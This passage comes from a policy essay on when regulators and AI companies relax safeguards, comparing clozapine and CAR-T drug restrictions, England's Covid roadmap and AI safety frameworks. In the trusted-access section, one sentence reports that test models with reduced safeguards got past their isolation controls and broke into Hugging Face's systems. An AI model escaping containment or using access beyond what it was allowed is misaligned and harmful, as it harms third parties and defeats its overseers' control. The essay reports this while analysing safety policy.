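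Keeping people off the drug also caused harm. In a two-year trial of patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or went into hospital to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine. Among 10,000 such patients, that would mean 800 fewer attempts or admissions. These figures and those for the drug's risks cover different patients and different harms, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, the harm from keeping a restriction too long is rarely this easy to see.

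The FDA took the question to two advisory committees, which met jointly on 19 November 2024 and heard 29 speakers from the public. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), the members voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require doctors and pharmacists to document and check blood results through the REMS, and 14 to 1 that it did not require the program's compulsory education. Most expected doctors to keep testing, as they already did with other dangerous drugs without a REMS. Some expected a few lapses but thought better access outweighed them. Psychiatric News (2024) quotes one member, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, who hoped for ways to support testing without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

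The only dissenter on documentation wanted to keep a simpler version of it for the first 18 weeks of treatment, when the risk is highest. This would have spared long-term patients the paperwork and covered at least 12 of the 25 cases in the veterans' data. However, the start of treatment is also when doctors are most likely to choose something else because of an extra requirement.

Members also worried that the programme's focus on neutropenia drew attention away from clozapine's other dangers, such as severe constipation and inflammation of the heart. De las Cuevas (2025) makes a similar point in *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, noting that neutropenia accounted for only 2.3% of the clozapine deaths in US reports to a global database. But many of those patients were having regular blood tests, without which the share could have been higher.

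The FDA does not have to follow its advisers, but in this case it did. On 24 February 2025 it told doctors, pharmacies and patients that they no longer needed to take part in the REMS, and on 13 June it formally removed the programme. It had found that the programme was no longer necessary to ensure that clozapine's benefits outweighed the risk of severe neutropenia (FDA, 2025). The drug still carries the agency's most prominent warning, and the FDA still recommends the same schedule of blood tests, but the tests are no longer a condition of supply.

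### How many patients went without

Just under 148,000 people in the United States received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. The FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million people had schizophrenia that other drugs could not control, so at most 18% of them were taking clozapine. The REMS explains only some of the gap of 670,000 to 1.05 million people. Clozapine doesn't suit everyone, and the FDA also cited its other side effects, the difficulty of seeing a psychiatrist, gaps in insurance and doctors' unfamiliarity with the drug.

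The briefing document also said that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) withdrew that sentence and reported instead that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. Both figures concern patients who might have lost the drug under stricter enforcement, not people who actually went without it.

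The most direct evidence of harm comes from a survey of doctors, only about a quarter of whom responded. Of the 196 who did, 60% agreed that the safety requirements had often delayed treatment, but 66% thought it reasonable to require certification.

The FDA therefore lifted the restrictions without a reliable estimate of how many people they had kept from treatment and without proof that the programme was useless. If it had required that proof first, the programme would probably still exist, because patchy enforcement made its effect almost impossible to measure.

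### Since the removal

Preusch and colleagues looked for a change in prescribing in the records of 62 US health care organisations. The average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.86 per 10,000 person-months before March 2025 to 14.99 afterwards. The rate climbed over the following year, with no immediate jump. The share of patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had a clozapine prescription in a given month rose from about 6% to 7%.

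The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose after the FDA removed the REMS, but the number fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose because the number of patients in the records who could have started clozapine fell faster, from about 157,000 to 103,000. If the patients who disappeared from the records were less likely to need clozapine, the rate would have risen even if doctors had not changed how they prescribed. The study also had no comparison group. It is weak evidence that removing the REMS increased prescribing, and it provides no evidence about neutropenia because the researchers did not count cases.

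Clinics tested patients less often during the COVID-19 pandemic, which provided some indirect evidence on safety. Psychiatric News (2025) reports a study in which people who had taken clozapine for at least a year were no more likely to develop severe neutropenia during the pandemic. This supports less frequent testing for established patients, but not for those in their first few months.

Ending the clozapine REMS also ended its registry, so the FDA no longer receives every participating patient's blood results. In 2016, the FDA similarly stopped requiring prescribers of the abortion drug mifepristone to report non-fatal complications. The clozapine registry had worked badly, and the FDA can still use side-effect reports and insurance records. But when a regulator lifts a safeguard it may need to restore, it should check that it will still have the data to tell whether restoring it is necessary.

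De las Cuevas cites reports that some pharmacies and insurers kept demanding the old checks after the FDA had dropped them.

### A faster case: CAR-T cell therapies

CAR-T cell therapies treat blood cancers by altering a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. The treatments can also cause a dangerous immune reaction or damage the nervous system. The FDA therefore required hospitals that offered them to be certified and to keep tocilizumab, a drug that treats the immune reaction, immediately available.

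On 26 June 2025 the FDA removed the REMS for all six products in the class. It explained that cancer specialists now had established guidelines and extensive experience with both side effects, and that reports of them had remained stable (FDA, 2025). It also shortened the recommended monitoring, reducing the minimum stay near a treatment centre from four weeks to two (Eglovitch, 2025).

The earliest CAR-T products were under restrictions for about eight years. Two others gained approval in early 2021, according to Informa Connect's *FDA removes safety restrictions on some CAR-T cancer therapies*, so their restrictions lasted just over four years. Restrictions on clozapine lasted more than 35 years, almost ten of them under the REMS.

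One reason for the difference is that the main CAR-T side effects usually appear within days or weeks of a single treatment, in hospitals that monitor for them. Doctors could also apply lessons from the first products to later ones. The profession had also organised to ask for a change. ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025) describes a June 2023 workshop where the society, which represents cell therapy specialists, brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others to review the safety requirements.

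Missing data only partly explains clozapine's long wait. A study published in 1993 had already found 73 cases of severe neutropenia among early US patients, only two of them fatal. De las Cuevas calls the delay regulatory inertia. The FDA has a partial defence, because those patients were under a strict weekly testing rule, so the study could not show whether doctors would test without one. But the agency did not commission the studies that addressed this question until 2023, and it stopped enforcing the programme only about 17 months later.

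The FDA also kept some requirements for CAR-T. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers and other late effects. Eight years of experience provides much more evidence about a reaction that begins within two weeks than about a cancer that might take a decade to appear. A company relaxing an AI safeguard could likewise drop a restriction aimed at quick harms while continuing to monitor for slow or rare ones.

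### What made the evidence usable

The FDA could learn from experience with clozapine because the active ingredient has not changed since 1989, so all the studies describe one drug. AI models change much faster. Fable 5.1, for example, came only a few months after Fable 5. A company could keep one version unchanged long enough to study it, but by then most of its customers might have moved to the next. CAR-T shows that evidence can carry over between similar products when there is good reason to think they cause harm in the same way. This is harder to argue for a new AI model, because its developer has usually tried to make it more capable, and greater capability can make misuse more dangerous.

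The FDA also knew which harm to look for. This is partly true for AI, since companies can name specific dangers, such as working exploits or help with a biological weapon. But attackers adapt to weaker safeguards, whereas a drug's effect on bone marrow doesn't change when doctors test less often. Attackers look for gaps, share what they find and may return to a model they had given up on once they hear that its safeguards are weaker. The rate of misuse before a relaxation therefore predicts the later rate less reliably than the rate of a side effect would.

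Severe neutropenia is easy to count because a laboratory can measure a patient's neutrophils, and any count below 500 per microlitre qualifies. To calculate a rate, researchers also need to know how many people took the drug and for how long. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can log every request, so it has better records of use than any drug regulator, but it has much worse records of harm. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network does not report it, and investigators may never find out which model the criminal used. If the developer releases the model's weights, it cannot count uses either.

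Finally, the body that judged the evidence, the FDA, did not sell the drug. The manufacturers' reports were inconclusive, and the FDA had the authority, money and data to commission better studies. Sellers also sometimes benefit from keeping restrictions. The REMS statute forbids companies from using safety restrictions to block or delay cheaper generic versions of their drugs, and an established AI company might welcome a costly safeguard that its smaller rivals couldn't afford.

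Most decisions to relax an AI safeguard lack this separation, because the company that sells the model also judges the evidence. Of the four conditions, independent judgement would be the easiest for governments and companies to provide, because it depends on who runs the tests and sees the records, not on how AI models behave.

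## How AI companies and the EU AI Act tie relaxation to evidence

The FDA lifted its restrictions under a statute it could not change, whereas AI companies mostly follow rules they write themselves and publish as safety frameworks. These frameworks contain detailed conditions for adding safeguards but very few for removing them.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

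The core of the policy was its if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a specified level of capability, the company had to apply specified stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted a way to handle risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to strengthen its defences against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not do so in time, it would have to pause.

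These commitments require a safeguard once a model reaches a certain capability, but they don't specify what happens to the safeguard if the model turns out to be less capable than the company feared. A rule for removal needs a second commitment, that the company may remove the safeguard if the model is below the threshold. Jared Kaplan's remark about returning Claude to ASL-2 was an informal version of this second commitment.

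Even a two-way rule would seldom relax safeguards, because a model's measured capability rarely falls. Users find better ways to get results from a model after its release, even though the model itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Both companies also measure some dangers against a fixed baseline, so a rival's progress can't bring a model back under the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new kinds of weapon is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

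Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks instead compares each jailbreak with the tools attackers have today. A fixed baseline stops companies from citing one another's models to justify a lower classification for their own. But it also means the threshold can't reflect a real fall in marginal risk, so companies have to account for that elsewhere. OpenAI does so when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose.

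Thresholds are also hard to apply. Anthropic's recent models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

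The company applied the stricter safeguards without having shown that the model was dangerous. The same uncertainty will make them hard to remove, because it usually also keeps a company from showing that a model is safe.

### What the frameworks let companies remove

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes one of its firmest promises about models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections or replace them with measures that are "equally or more robust". Unlike a downward clause, this promise does not allow the company to weaken protection, no matter how reassuring the evidence is.

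The promise still allows relaxation, because it only requires the classifiers to be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for ASL-3. Anything beyond that is optional, probably including much of the very wide safety margin on Fable 5. ASL-3 also allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, so Anthropic can grant more exemptions without breaking its promise. Robustness means how hard a safeguard is to get around, so a classifier that blocks far fewer harmless questions can be just as robust.

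For safeguards in general, Anthropic relies on a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which describes the safeguards in place and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Between reports, Anthropic can relax a safeguard first and explain afterwards, but it must track and report noteworthy changes from what it described. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

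Anthropic might not have to explain a relaxed safeguard for about seven months. Each report need only cover the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that cut-off could be left until the next report, which can come six months after the last. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, but not when it weakens a safeguard on an existing one. The FDA, by contrast, makes its finding before it lifts a restriction.

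The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if the Trust requests it, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model capable enough to automate AI research.

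At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it must review whether they are sufficient. It has set no equivalent procedure for evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary.

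Under OpenAI's framework, a large relaxation would still need a new assessment. The framework covers any significant change in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the change makes earlier safety reports inapplicable. A series of small relaxations could avoid a new assessment, since each one might leave the earlier reports roughly applicable.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, raises a more basic objection, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, OpenAI could judge a safeguard sufficient both before and after weakening it.

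OpenAI plans to replace this text. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The new version may also affect how OpenAI meets its legal duties, because the company uses parts of the framework to show that it complies with Californian and EU law (OpenAI, 2026).

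Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, ties safeguards to "critical capability levels." The company can update the safeguards after launch, but it has not specified what finding would let it remove one.

### Relaxing by rewriting the rules

With so few rules for removing safeguards, companies have mostly loosened their commitments by amending their frameworks. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy had required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of autonomy. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level did not call for stricter safeguards and made it a trigger for more testing instead.

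The same version extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) had completed its latest evaluations three days late and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work. OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025, when it stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade under the Preparedness Framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

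In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely effective jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the model. Anthropic may well be right, but it justified the change with an argument rather than a test result, and nobody outside the company had to accept that argument.

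Anthropic's board must approve any amendment to the company's policy, in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Outsiders can therefore follow every change, but Anthropic doesn't have to make any finding before it amends the policy. Its promise of "equally or more robust" protection also binds it only until it adopts a version that omits the promise.

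### Narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a user who asked about a blood test could get an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It started with a safeguard it knew was too broad, which gave everyone else the model sooner but disadvantaged people with questions about biology.

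Anthropic released the improved classifier on 7 August 2026, just over eight weeks after launch. To improve it, Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted content from blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%.

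Fable 5 can now explain symptoms and lab results, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and designing molecules still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers benefit little.

Anthropic did not publish how often the new classifier misses dangerous requests, how that compares with the old one, or how well it resists jailbreaks. The 85% figure doesn't measure any of these. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 requests in a day, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 20 dangerous requests or none.

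The check for harmful requests addresses the right question, but "generally" is vague. It could describe a classifier that catches 99.9% of dangerous requests or one that catches 95%, and the second lets through 50 times as many. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the requests its classifier misses, since attackers would use them. Publishing an overall miss rate on a private set of test requests would reveal much less.

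Anthropic also hadn't announced in advance what the new classifier had to achieve before replacing the old one. Users knew the company wanted to relax the safeguard, but they couldn't tell how close it was to doing so or whether it had met its own standard. Some of this information may appear later, because each Risk Report must discuss how effective the current safeguards are.

The update was at least easier to test in advance than many relaxations. Anthropic had concluded only that a better classifier could recognise more of the harmless questions, not that Fable 5 was less dangerous. A company can test a classifier on sample requests before it changes anything for users, without waiting to see whether anyone comes to harm.

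### Trusted access

Anthropic plans to let professional biologists use its most capable models through trusted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program already gives verified professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The idea goes back to at least 2024, when Anthropic said it would judge potential partners by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. This vetting was meant to compensate for weaker safeguards.

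OpenAI likewise accepts trust in users as an argument that a release is safe. It can show that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Trusted access relies on the third argument in place of one of the others, so OpenAI's framework allows it without a separate clause for lowering safeguards.

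The relaxation can be very large. OpenAI gave vetted users a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% of sensitive test requests, compared with 1.5% for the public model. These figures measure how far OpenAI relaxed the safeguard, but whether that was safe depends on who the vetted users are.

A rough calculation shows how effective vetting would have to be. If every dangerous user makes the same number of requests, the total dangerous help a model gives is proportional to n × s × c, where n is the number of users, s is the share who are dangerous and c is the share of their requests that the model completes. The average per user is proportional to s × c. GPT-5.6-Cyber's c is about 63 times the public model's, so vetting would have to cut s to about 1/63 of its public level for the average vetted user to get no more dangerous help than the average member of the public.

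The total amount of dangerous help also depends on the size of the group. With one vetted user for every thousand public ones, the vetted group would get only about 6% as much dangerous help as the public, even if vetting screened nobody out. But attackers have more reason than anyone to seek out the permissive version, so without good checks they could make up a larger share of the vetted group than of the public. Attackers who use the public model can also try jailbreaks until one works, so 1.5% may understate how much help they get.

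OpenAI's framework includes some ways to test the vetting. Testers can try to create accounts without being detected, and the company can check whether banned users can return. To support wider access, it can admit larger and larger groups and monitor each one for abuse. OpenAI doesn't specify how many users, or how much time without abuse, would justify the next step.

One argument for moving quickly is the "defender's window", which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes as a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available. As with the head start in Commey's model, access is most valuable early, and a long wait for evidence could use up the advantage.

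Vetting users does nothing about a danger that comes from the model itself. In 2026, OpenAI's own staff, who were about as trustworthy as users get, ran models with reduced safeguards to fully test what the models could do in cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When a rival's conduct is the trigger

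A company may also want to loosen its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

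OpenAI included the comparison with the rival to avoid a race to the bottom, and it should partly work. If every developer had the same clause, the least protective one could never use it, because no rival would be less protective. Safeguards therefore couldn't keep falling indefinitely, but the other developers could weaken theirs until they were only slightly more protective than the least protective developer's.

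If that developer had published a powerful model's weights with no safeguards, almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would count as more protective, and the only real limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk. A rival that still controlled its model could improve its safeguards, and OpenAI would then have to tighten its own to remain more protective.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the rules may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

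Anthropic has had a provision about rivals since 2023, and its role has grown, as Williams and Freund recount.

| Version of the policy | What Anthropic undertook | How rivals' conduct could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | It might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
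| October 2024 | The same | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | To keep its existing protections, with no general promise to pause | It will apply stricter safeguards to its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |

Until it rewrote its policy in 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The promise was still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

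Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping it. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had been slow to act, so regulation was not holding the others back. No company could put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which has described its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". The capability thresholds had also proved so ambiguous that approaching one did little to persuade anyone else to act.

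Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any rule triggered by evidence has this weakness if the company that pays for the safeguard also decides whether the evidence meets the threshold.

The rewrite relaxed Anthropic's promises about future safeguards but did not weaken any already in place. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher if competitors do, or if it is clearly ahead of them. The stricter rules apply only when the company has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. In those cases the stricter rules, which used to apply by default, no longer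 do.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought heavy public scrutiny, and they don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now copy its weaker promises without adopting its new reports. Williams and Freund argue that if the underlying problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should do more to push for regulation.

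They came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If the company had kept the promise and relied on the exception for rivals, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. This is a good reason to prefer a weak promise that a company will keep to a strong one that it will break. But it doesn't show that the weak promise is enough, so their point about regulation becomes more important.

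### Removing duties under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which does not sell AI models, decides whether to remove uses from the act's high-risk list. The act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on the listed uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing students. The EU has postponed the start of these duties.

Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use from the list of high-risk uses if the use no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people use such systems, what harm they have already caused and how easily someone can correct a bad outcome. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change, normally within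 three months.

Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The Commission can add a use in an area the list covers if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. A use with a smaller but still significant risk would not qualify today, but if it were already on the list, the Commission could not remove it. This difference is somewhat useful because it keeps a borderline use from moving on and off the list every time the evidence shifts a little.

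The condition about overall protection may be the stricter one. If a hiring tool treats applicants fairly because the act makes its supplier check for bias, taking the tool off the list would reduce protection unless another law required the same checks.

Article 52(5) applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

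Under this EU AI Act rule, a developer must wait six months before it can present its evidence and ask the Commission for a reassessment. Its duties continue after that date until the Commission decides otherwise. The wait spares the Commission from constant requests, but a developer might replace a model before the six months are up.

By its wording, Article 52(5) also leaves out many of the largest models, because it covers only those that the Commission itself designated. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, and can argue at that point that its model is an exception. The amount of computation used to train a model never falls, so to lose that status later, the model would have to wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

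Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. The assessment can lead to additions or removals, and if the Commission does nothing afterwards, both lists stay as they are. The yearly duty lasts as long as the Commission's power to amend the high-risk list. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The act also requires broader reviews by August 2028 and August 2029.

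Only the yearly assessment has visibly been used. In the summer of 2025, the Commission asked about possible changes to both lists in a public consultation on high-risk AI. It has not removed any use under Article 7(3), and no developer has publicly asked for a reassessment under Article 52(5). Because the EU postponed the high-risk duties, the Commission has not yet seen how the listed uses fare under them, so it would have to base any early removal on other evidence.

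## The case for combining a date with a test

The AI Act has both a test for taking a use off the high-risk list and a yearly assessment of that list, but it does not connect them. Nobody has to apply the test by any date, and the act's *Article 112* requires the European Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary". The yearly assessment can also be late. In March 2026 the European Parliament's culture committee complained that the Commission had missed the deadline for the previous one.

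Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern across eight EU digital laws. Six weaken their review requirements with phrases such as "where appropriate", and under all eight only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel wants legislators to set thresholds in advance and let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review when a threshold is crossed.

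People who favour combined rules want a date when someone must review the evidence and a test the evidence must meet before safeguards are relaxed. A combined rule can have up to four parts.

| Part | What it does | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date | Rules out any relaxation before that day, however good the evidence looks | Decisions based on a few quiet weeks, and changes that catch people unprepared |
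| Test | Allows the relaxation only after a stated finding | Relaxing a safeguard while the danger is still there |
| Backstop date | Makes the change take effect even without the finding | A safeguard that lasts because nobody runs the test, or because someone keeps making it harder |
| Re-tightening trigger | Restores the safeguard after a stated finding | Mistaken relaxations, and dangers that grow later |

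Let E be the earliest date, T the day somebody makes the required finding and B the backstop date. The change takes effect at min(B, max(E, T)). If E is 1 March and B is 1 December, a finding in January leads to a change on 1 March, and a finding in June leads to a change in June. Without a finding, the change takes effect on 1 December. A fixed date is the special case in which E and B are the same day, and a pure evidence trigger has no E or B.

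Few real rules have all four parts. OpenAI could have avoided some confusion over adult content in ChatGPT with just two of them, by announcing that the feature would come no earlier than December 2025 and only once its age checks were good enough.

### England's 2021 roadmap

In February 2021 England was in its third Covid lockdown, and more than 17 million people in the UK had received a vaccine. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out four steps for lifting the restrictions. Schools would reopen on 8 March. Shops and outdoor dining would follow no earlier than 12 April, and indoor dining and cinemas no earlier than 17 May. The last step, no earlier than 21 June, would remove all legal limits on social contact.

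Before each step, ministers had to be satisfied of four things:

- the vaccination programme was continuing successfully
- vaccines were sufficiently effective at reducing hospital admissions and deaths
- infections did not risk a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on hospitals
- new variants had not fundamentally changed the risks.

At least five weeks had to pass between steps. Four weeks allowed time for the data to reflect the previous step and for scientists to analyse them, and the fifth gave the public notice of the next step. Without this gap, ministers would have judged each step mostly on infections caught before the previous one. The government stretched the rule once, when it treated the end of the "stay at home" order on 29 March as the second half of step 1 and reopened shops only two weeks later.

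The second and third steps went ahead on their earliest dates. By June, the more infectious Delta variant was spreading quickly, and one vaccine dose gave much weaker protection against it than two. On 14 June, Prime Minister Boris Johnson postponed the last step by four weeks to 19 July so that more adults could have their second dose.

In a modelling study in *The Lancet*, Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect of the delay. They found that Delta was about 76% more transmissible than the previously dominant variant. In their central scenario, lifting the restrictions on 21 June might have led to a peak of 3,900 hospital admissions a day (plausible range 1,500 to 5,700). Waiting until 19 July cut the projected peak to 1,400 (700 to 1,700).

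These are projections, and nobody can observe what would have happened if England had reopened in June. Actual admissions stayed below 1,400 a day that summer and autumn, so the model may have been too pessimistic about both dates. It is still plausible that the delay reduced admissions, because vaccinators used the four weeks to give more doses. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned when the delay was announced that at some point further waiting would only postpone hospital admissions. Similarly, extending an AI safeguard that gives defenders time to repair their software gains little if they have stopped making repairs.

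A fixed schedule would have lifted the restrictions on 21 June, unless ministers changed it. A test with no dates might have produced the same delay, but businesses would not have known when to hire staff or order stock. The roadmap gave them a date to plan around, as long as they allowed for it to move.

The tests were vague and contained no numbers, and the government that had promised to reopen the country also judged whether they had been met. When Johnson announced the delay, he said he was confident that England would not need to wait beyond 19 July, which made the new date an informal backstop. Reported cases in the UK then rose from under 8,000 a day to more than 30,000, but on 12 July ministers decided that England had passed. They had a reasonable argument, because vaccination had made each infection much less likely to end in hospital. But a second delay would have been embarrassing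 after Johnson's assurance, and an outsider could not tell how much that had influenced the decision.

The roadmap also set no condition for tightening restrictions again. Robert Goodwill, then a Conservative MP, told constituents that the government was moving cautiously so that progress would be "irreversible". Caution makes a reversal less likely, but a new variant could still make one necessary. In September 2021 the government published a "Plan B" of measures, such as compulsory masks, that it would bring back if hospitals came under unsustainable pressure. It used them in December, when the Omicron variant arrived.

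### Medicines licensed for a year at a time

The EU combines a date with a test for medicines that treat seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases. It can grant a conditional marketing authorisation when the available data are not yet comprehensive but suggest that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. This authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to complete further studies. *Fast to market vs robustness of data* (Skovlund, 2024) contrasts this with a standard authorisation, which needs a single renewal after five years.

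The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the new data at least once a year. According to the EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisations give patients access to important new medicines earlier*, its committee then recommends either renewing the conditional authorisation, declining to renew it, or converting it into a standard one.

Here the relaxation comes first, because patients get the drug before the evidence is complete. The drug company loses its licence unless it applies for renewal each year. This resembles the waivers in the SANDBOX Act, and an AI company could run trusted access to a model the same way, with permission that lapses each year unless the user's record supports renewing it.

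The EMA reviewed the first ten years of the scheme, from 2006 to 2016. Conversion to a standard authorisation took four years on average, so a typical converted drug went through several annual reviews first. About 30% of the required studies and other obligations needed an extension.

The four-year average covers only the drugs that had moved to standard authorisation. RAPS (2017) reports that 11 of the 30 conditional authorisations had become standard ones and that companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccine authorisations for commercial reasons. The other 17 were still conditional. Some were recent, but any that had already waited more than four years would raise the average once they converted.

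The EU had not revoked or suspended any of the 30 approvals. Perhaps the EMA had chosen well at the start, or perhaps it found it hard to take a drug away from seriously ill patients. Prescrire (2017), a French bulletin that reviews medicines, warned that unless the EMA became more demanding, patients could spend a long time on drugs that did more harm than good.

The annual reviews have not clearly made companies faster at reaching full approval. In the United States, the FDA's accelerated approval scheme also lets drugs onto the market early, but without compulsory annual reviews. BioCentury's *FDA turning conditional approvals to full faster than EMA* (2021) found a higher rate of conversion to full approval at the FDA. However, the American scheme started earlier, in 1992, so its drugs have had more time to convert, and the two agencies don't admit the same drugs. The comparison therefore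 can't show whether annual reviews help, but it doesn't support the idea that they are enough to keep companies on schedule.

The EU has since ended some conditional authorisations, though slowly. In 2014 it authorised Translarna for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Later studies failed to confirm that the drug worked, and in September 2023 the EMA's committee recommended against renewal. The Commission sent the case back for review and did not end the authorisation until March 2025. The company could keep selling the drug until then because a conditional authorisation stays valid while a renewal application is pending. The one-year limit gave regulators a regular opportunity to refuse renewal, but the licence did not lapse automatically when studies failed to confirm the drug's benefit.

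### When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin

EU legislators considered and rejected a combined rule for AI in 2025 and 2026, while deciding when the AI Act's high-risk duties should start. Companies were waiting for overdue harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out how to meet the duties. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

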